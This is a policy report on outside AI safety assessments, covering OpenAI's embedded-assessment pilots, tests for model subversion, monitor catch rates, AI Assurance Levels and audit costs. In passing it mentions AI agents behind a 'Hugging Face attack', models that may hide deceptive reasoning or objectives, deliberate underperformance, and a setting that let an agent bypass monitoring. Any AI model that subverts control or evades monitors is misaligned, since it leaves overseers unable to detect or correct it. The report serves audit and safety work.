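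On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the company and can examine internal material. Apollo's team has six people and four months for the pilot, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) maintains that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

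- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model ever attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

The training claim concerns past events, and OpenAI has the records. Assessors could read the training examples, check what OpenAI's reward programs scored highly, and search the model's training attempts for cases where subversion earned a good score. They could identify a single faulty dataset fairly easily, but a weak incentive spread across hundreds of training tasks would be harder to find because each task might look harmless.

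They would also need to know how OpenAI responded to warning signs. If its engineers saw a model reasoning about deceiving them, they might keep adding training examples with more pleasant reasoning until the warning signs stopped. This could remove the tendency, or it could just teach the model not to write it down. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to document each such decision and what prompted it. It concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is acceptable, so even a complete record might be hard to judge.

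In its announcement, OpenAI worded the claim about tests more narrowly than Apollo did, saying that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". This claim covers a finite set of tests, so assessors can check it fully by running them. Its value as evidence about the model depends on how strong and realistic the tests are. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so it would arguably have counted against this claim for the models involved, but not against the claim about internal use.

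Internal use is also finite. If OpenAI has logged every session, assessors can search a complete record, which they need to prove that something never happened. But METR's experience suggests that they would find gaps, altered records and far more text than they could read. They would have to rely on automatic monitors, so the claim that no model attempted subversion would be no more reliable than the claim that OpenAI would detect an attempt.

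Assessors can test monitors by inserting subversive reasoning into transcripts and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 80% and a model had made ten independent attempts, the chance that they missed all ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If it had made only one, the chance would be 20%. Such monitors could show that the model does not attempt subversion often, but not that it never has. Real attempts may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

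Monitoring a model's reasoning also requires the model to write it down. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni refer to a drop in how well observers can monitor the written reasoning of the company's Astra-class models. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence for those models than for their predecessors.

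### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can therefore report an unwelcome conclusion without OpenAI's consent, but readers may not be able to check the reasons for it.

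A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, meaning an official company statement. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it apparently could not repeat the engineer's remark.

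This protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory, and a false formal statement would be a serious matter for the company. But it also gives OpenAI some control over which facts become public, and it works only if employees speak freely in the first place. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them and none could read Slack, the staff messaging platform.

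OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

Employees may also have become more cautious. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote the letter, were safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the previous week. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders in ways that used to be normal. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information. The letter gives only their side, but an assessor who depends on candid conversations has reason to worry whichever side is right.

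Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

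However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public, and an outsider reading a favourable report on the released models would not know about it.

The other two pilots have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's pilot looked much like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is not designed to give outsiders evidence.

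*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also set out general principles for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. The delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. But when the accusation is about how a model behaves, the public could be using the faulty model while the assessors wait.

Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thought the same was true of the programme as a whole, but he welcomed it because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and chosen credible partners.

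### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

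Outsiders can compare the complaint with what the two sides announced in November. Apollo Research described an assessment of models throughout training, testing and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's announcement listed all four claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" public and unreleased models and checkpoints, along with relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. The plural "models" is hard to reconcile with a single model, but the word "selected" left OpenAI to decide how much Apollo would see. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke the agreement or Apollo expected more than it was promised.

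If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best establish that one part of one model's training did not reward subversion. An incentive in another part could still have shaped the model, and Apollo could learn nothing from the records about what OpenAI's models had done in internal use. Apollo could publish an accurate report as long as it stated the narrower claim and OpenAI did not present it as the broader one.

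Apollo could raise the problem less than three weeks after the pilot was announced because it had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned of the dispute only from the final report, or not at all.

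## Which methods worked, and what they would cost a frontier developer

NASA's review of Toyota's software satisfied the US government in 2011, but an Oklahoma jury heard other experts in 2013 and blamed the electronics. Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results satisfied regulators for years, until road measurements contradicted them. A method of proving a negative claim has therefore worked only if the accuser, a court or a regulator accepted the evidence and later facts did not overturn it.

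The table applies this standard to the main disputes. The third column shows whether the evidence was weakest in its coverage of possible hiding places, the identity of the thing inspected, or the checker's independence.

| Allegation | Evidence for the denial | Weakest on | Who accepted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's electronics made cars speed up | NASA's review of code and hardware | Coverage | US regulators, but not a jury | Later experts found errors in what Toyota had told NASA |
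| Volkswagen's diesels broke emissions limits | Official laboratory tests | Coverage | Regulators, for years | Volkswagen admitted cheating |
| Huawei's equipment could help China spy | A laboratory that read its source code | Identity | Britain, until 2020 | Britain ordered the equipment out of 5G without announcing a backdoor |
| TikTok could serve Beijing | Oracle's control of data and code | Coverage | Not the US government, until ByteDance gave up control | New owners kept Oracle in much the same role |
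| Kaspersky's software could help Russia spy | Centres where visitors could read the code | Coverage | Not the US government | The US banned sales |
| Nvidia's H20 chip had a kill switch | A public denial without test results | Independence | Nobody, as far as is known | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
| Anthropic could reach the military's copy of Claude | Sworn statements about a network the Pentagon controlled | Coverage | A federal judge in California | The government changed its argument and won in another court |
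| Apple could keep users' AI requests | Attestation and published software | Independence | No court or regulator has ruled | Researchers found lax checks but no stored requests |
| Anthropic secretly made Claude worse | Two published post-mortems | Independence | Unclear | Anthropic admitted several faults and a deliberate change |
| LinkedIn trained AI on private messages | Evidence shown privately to the accuser's lawyer | Coverage | The accuser's lawyer | The customer dropped his suit |
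| ChatGPT often repeats newspaper articles | Searches of training data and user logs | Independence | Not the newspapers | No ruling by early November 2026 |
| OpenAI copied Scarlett Johansson's voice | A contract, recordings and a casting call | Independence | The Washington Post | OpenAI had already withdrawn the voice |
| DeepSeek used rivals' answers and banned chips | Its own statements to a journal's reviewers | Coverage | Not the US government | New accusations followed |
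| Alibaba's Qwen sends data to China | Outsiders' tests of the public weights | Coverage | Most outside researchers thought it an accident | Nobody has established the cause |
| OpenAI's agents did more than it knew or admitted | METR's investigation on site | Coverage | METR, within agreed limits | OpenAI began longer assessments |

### Why some denials succeeded

Only LinkedIn's denial and Anthropic's claim that it could not reach the military's copy of Claude clearly meet both conditions. In both cases, someone with a strong interest in finding the company guilty could examine the evidence. LinkedIn also had to explain only who could use one store of messages, and the Pentagon had to check only one network. OpenAI's account of its Sky voice was similarly simple and comes close, although the Washington Post was not the accuser.

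Neither success depended on advanced cryptography or a long audit. Apple built the most elaborate system in the table, but nobody has yet used it to settle an accusation. Newer methods may do better once someone relies on them in a dispute, but there has been little time for that, or for new facts to overturn the 2026 results. NASA's report, by contrast, has faced criticism for 15 years.

Good evidence repeatedly failed to persuade accusers who distrusted the company's owner or government. Britain had good reason to trust the Banbury laboratory's reports, but the reports could not show what Huawei would do under new sanctions or on orders from Beijing. Kaspersky likewise could not show what it would do on orders from Moscow. American officials accepted Oracle as TikTok's inspector only after ByteDance had given up control.

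Before paying for more evidence, an accused developer can ask what would change the accuser's mind. If no evidence would do so while the current owner remains, a sale, or a system that the customer runs itself, may achieve more than another audit. The Pentagon could have used Claude on an isolated network without trusting Anthropic's staff, but its lawyers then objected to how Anthropic trained the model, which isolation did not address.

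These cases are a biased sample of accusations, because a company that resolves a customer's suspicion with a phone call and a log file rarely makes the news. Cheap methods therefore probably work more often than the table suggests.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Customers and regulators also need a way to tell a quick check from a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they gave "with very high uncertainty".

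| Level | Time | Estimated cost | A negative claim it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | "We tested this system and did not find the behaviour" | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | "The company did not skip its release checks for this model" | Secret training runs and problems outside the samples |
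| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | "There was no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of a model, with its safety filters on and off, and read a few internal documents. They take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 they also see some of the model's internal workings, samples of its training data and logs, and records of how the company used its chips. They interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that the samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

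AAL-3 auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They watch training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the audited company must pay them. AAL-4 adds several teams that work independently, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and hardware attestation. Auditors would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

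A great strength of the scheme is that it requires an audit of the whole company. An auditor who examines only a developer's best-known product can correctly clear it and miss a riskier model that only staff use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

The levels are harder to apply to a single accusation, because each one combines a length of time, a depth of access and a degree of independence. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, less than an AAL-1 audit would take, but they read unedited reasoning and questioned staff, as AAL-2 auditors would. The Pentagon could thoroughly check Anthropic's access to one network without auditing the rest of the company. A developer answering one allegation should therefore state how strong the evidence is for that claim, not just the level of the audit.

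Other researchers doubt that the evidence at the lower levels can support the claims governments care about most. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective. They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, but want laws to restrict how much weight the tests carry as evidence that a model has no hidden objective. They would add evidence from the model's internal workings, though they concede that the methods for obtaining it are not yet mature. Their argument is a serious objection to using AAL-1 to rebut an allegation of deception. It applies less strongly to AAL-2, because auditors at that level would have some access to the model's internals when looking for deliberate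 underperformance.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the existing audit proposals, including the AALs, tests whether the company's staff understand their own systems. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research, because an engineer can honestly tell an auditor that training code written by an AI agent contains nothing suspicious without having understood it.

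Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. Some contributors to their paper work for such organisations, which would gain business if developers adopted the scheme.

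### Assumptions behind the cost estimates

The following estimates of what it would cost to answer an accusation assume an imaginary frontier developer with 100,000 AI chips, whose latest model has 2 trillion weights and took 100 million chip-hours to train. They also assume that a chip-hour costs $2, the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3 ($5.6 million for 2.8 million hours). At that rate, the training run cost $200 million, and using every chip for a year costs about $1.75 billion (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2).

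The estimates here use a cost of $10,000 per person per week, or $500,000 for a 50-week year. That may be too low. AVERI, the audit institute Brundage founded, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, or about $930,000 each, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. However, that money may have to last more than a year.

| Claim | Estimated cost | Staff time | Delay | Secrets exposed | Needed beforehand |
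|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remote access to a delivered copy | $220,000, then $30,000 per update | 20 person-weeks | 5 weeks | The software that runs the model and the customer's network plans | A copy on the customer's machines and a fingerprint from the day of delivery |
| A named dataset not used | $10 million | 100 person-weeks | 10 weeks | All training data and the training program | A complete training transcript, with fingerprints published at the time |
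| No training run above 10 million chip-hours this year | $23–91 million | 1,500 person-weeks | About 2 months after the year ends | The size and timing of every job | A list of all chips, and network taps working from 1 January |
| Covert action against users in fewer than one in 10 million tasks | $3.9 million | 217 person-weeks | 4 months | Users' conversations, the model's reasoning and its weights | Complete logs that nobody can secretly alter |

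The costs and delays are estimates, and real ones could easily be several times higher or lower. They exclude the cost of any lawsuit.

### No remote access to a delivered copy

The developer claims that its staff cannot reach one copy of its model on a customer's network. Three outside security testers spend four weeks (12 person-weeks) listing and testing every account, cable and update route. The developer's engineers and lawyers spend another eight person-weeks, bringing the labor cost to $200,000. The customer then disconnects the system for a week to see whether it keeps working. If the model needs 64 chips, that week costs about $22,000 (64 chips × 168 hours × $2 per chip-hour).

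Each new version needs a shorter check, perhaps three person-weeks. The customer also has to own the machines. The chips alone would cost $1.9 million at $30,000 each, but a military customer would probably buy them anyway.

Of the four claims, this one takes the least work to prove because there are few routes to check and the customer controls the network. The developer's main risk is that someone steals the weights from the customer, a risk it accepted when it delivered the copy. The tests would not find a hidden trigger that the developer had trained into the model.

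### A named dataset not used

Searching the training data is cheap. If the data contains 50 trillion tokens, or about 200 terabytes, 1,000 processor cores searching 5 megabytes a second each would finish in 11 hours. At five cents per core-hour, the search would cost about $550.

Showing that the developer really used this data costs much more. With a training transcript, a verifier can re-run 300 of 10,000 segments. That is 3% of the training, or 3 million chip-hours, and costs $6 million. The developer also needs to have stored the checkpoints. At ten bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 20 terabytes, so 10,000 of them need 200 petabytes. At $15 a terabyte, the disks cost $3 million. Four outsiders and six employees working for ten weeks add $1 million, which brings the total to $10 million, or 5% of the cost of the training run.

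Re-runs on this scale would probably expose widespread falsification but miss a single false segment, so they are better evidence that a developer did not use a large dataset than that it did not use one novel.

Fingerprints may be the better bargain, because a developer that had published one for every batch during training could spend about $1 million on the search and the outsiders' work and skip most of the re-runs. A developer without these records could train a new model without the disputed data for $200 million, but that would not show how it had trained the old one. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data hidden from inspectors, but at the speeds measured so far they would cost far more than the re-runs.

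### No training run above a set size

Suppose the developer has promised not to train anything this year that uses more than 10 million chip-hours, a tenth of its last run. Its chips can supply 876 million chip-hours in a year, so a forbidden run could use as little as 1.1% of them. To rule one out, the records have to account for almost 99% of the capacity. If the verifier overestimated the computing needed for the declared jobs by 5%, the error could be as large as 44 million chip-hours, enough to hide four forbidden runs.

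If the verifier can recognise a false record, it does not need to check many records. By the rule of three, about 263 random checks (3 ÷ 0.0114) would have a 95% chance of hitting a run of that size. If each check means repeating an hour's work on 1,000 chips, the checks would cost $526,000 in total.

The equipment costs more. At $30,000 a chip, the developer's hardware is worth $3 billion, and the designers of the network taps described earlier hope the taps will cost 1% to 10% of that. Spread over four years, that is $7.5 million to $75 million a year. Twenty employees to maintain the records cost $10 million a year, and auditors cost another $5 million, which is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' figure of "several million dollars annually". The total is $23 million to $91 million a year, or 1.3% to 5.2% of what the computing costs. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the highest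 levels therefore looks low if it has to cover the monitoring equipment as well as the auditors.

Even after doing all this, the developer has shown nothing about chips it did not declare. The agreement also has to treat linked runs as one, because a developer could otherwise split a large model's training into runs that each stay below the limit.

### No covert action against users

A developer can try to show that its model acted covertly against users in fewer than one in 10 million of the tasks it carried out during a given period, but it cannot prove, however much it spends, that the model never will. If an automatic monitor catches 80% of such actions, then by the rule of three the developer must check 3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.0000001), or 37.5 million, randomly chosen tasks and find no confirmed case. If the record of each task has 20,000 tokens and the monitor costs $1 per million tokens, monitoring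 them all costs $750,000.

If the monitor raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 tasks, people would then have to examine 3,750 false alarms. At half an hour each, this would take 47 person-weeks and cost $470,000. Six assessors working for four months, as in Apollo's pilot, and four employees helping them would add 170 person-weeks, or $1.7 million. Another $1 million for computing would let the assessors test the model with its safeguards off and examine its internal workings. The total is about $3.9 million. Even with this result, the model could still take up to ten covert actions a week if the service handles 100 million tasks a week.

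The rate of false alarms greatly affects how much work a method requires. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That result is impressive in an experiment, but here a 1% rate would produce 375,000 false alarms and more than 90 years of work for one person.

The monitor also has to cover every task. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring completely. At $10,000 a week, those three weeks would have cost $30,000, so a developer would be wise to pay for a test like this before paying for the $3.9 million study. Until the developer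 fixes such a gap, finding nothing in the monitored tasks is no evidence about the unmonitored ones.

### Trading secrets for computing power

A developer can sometimes reveal less if it gives auditors more data or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small programs to act as auditors and varying their access, data and computing power. When these programs estimated whether simple models treated two groups differently, more queries and larger auditing programs helped more than access to the models' internals. A developer accused of that kind of bias could therefore allow extensive testing and keep its weights private.

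Access mattered most when the auditor had to detect a developer that answered one query with the model's response to another. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The first two experiments used small classifiers, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they suggest that a developer accused of cheating on its tests cannot make up for withholding access with a larger testing budget.

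Auditors also do not need their own copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model but not copy it. They considered evaluations at the developer's offices preferable but not yet feasible. METR carried out two such evaluations in 2026.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that running an audit inside a trusted execution environment requires both sides to agree on open code, but that the developer's program for running the model and the auditor's program for grading it may both contain trade secrets.

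Protecting the public service in the same way would be an ongoing cost. If the imaginary developer used half its chips to serve customers and the protection slowed those chips by 5%, it would lose computing worth about $44 million a year. Storing the model in escrow would take $30 worth of disk at one byte per weight. But the file cost $200 million to produce, and two full-time guards for it would add $1 million a year at the same staff rate.

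### Who should pay

Developers and philanthropists currently pay for most outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may start to approve whatever it shows them, which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. METR worked without a fee, which helps, but it still had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues would at least forbid payments that depend on the result and require auditors to wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

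Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as alternative sources of money, but recommend none because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers have reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but less reason to care about a claim they do not cover, such as whether a developer trained on a particular novel.

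Most accusers could not afford a $10 million investigation, but if the developer always had to pay, a rival could impose large costs on it with a weak accusation. A levy on developers' computing costs would avoid both problems if an independent body chose the auditors and required some specific evidence before starting an investigation. At 0.5%, the levy would raise about $8.8 million a year from the imaginary developer, enough for two studies like the one of covert action. The developer should still pay for its own logs and fingerprints, because only it can create them and it needs them before any dispute begins.

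Existing rules leave developers with more control than this. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so the developer selects the auditor. The European Union's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The evaluators then don't have to pay for access, but someone else still has to pay them for their work.

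Control over publication can matter as much as payment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported the following month that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing a ban on evaluators working for two developers at once, which would address this real risk without letting a company edit the results.

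No payer or auditor will satisfy everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) observes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. A government auditor can raise doubts too. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre were reporting informally to the White House.

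Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that without such supervision, outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

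### Liability and legal privilege

A statement is more believable if the person making it would suffer for lying. Anthropic's executives denied the allegations under oath, whereas Nvidia published its denial on a website. Likewise, an auditor's approval means little if the auditor faces no penalty for carelessly clearing a guilty company.

But the threat of a lawsuit can also make an auditor soften its criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers promise in the contract not to sue over honest testing and reporting within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. Under either protection, an auditor could still be held responsible for a favourable report it knew was false.

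Lawyers may advise a developer to keep the investigation secret. In the United States, legal privilege can prevent opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining a report that a company commissioned to get legal advice. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's guide to data breach investigations, explains that a report is more likely to stay protected if outside lawyers hired the investigators, the legal department paid, few people read the report, and it contained no recommendations for fixing the problem. When Capital One paid its investigators from a "business critical" budget, a court counted that against the bank.

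IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* says that no court has directly ruled on whether privilege protects reports from red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its faults. It says privilege will probably apply if lawyers direct the work in order to give legal advice and the company handles the results properly.

The conditions that protect a report also make it less convincing. The public has little reason to believe a document that the company's lawyers commissioned and nobody else may read. A developer could also order several confidential investigations and reveal only the most favourable. Debevoise warns that sharing a privileged document with an insurer may end the protection, so paying through one can also cause trouble.

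A company can run two separate investigations, as the retailer Target did after a data breach, with one team informing its lawyers and the other doing the ordinary technical work. An accused AI developer could do the same and make the second investigation public, promising before it began to let the investigators publish whatever they found. Its opponents might then use the findings in court, but accepting that risk would make the report more credible, since a developer that knew it was guilty would be less likely to agree to those terms.
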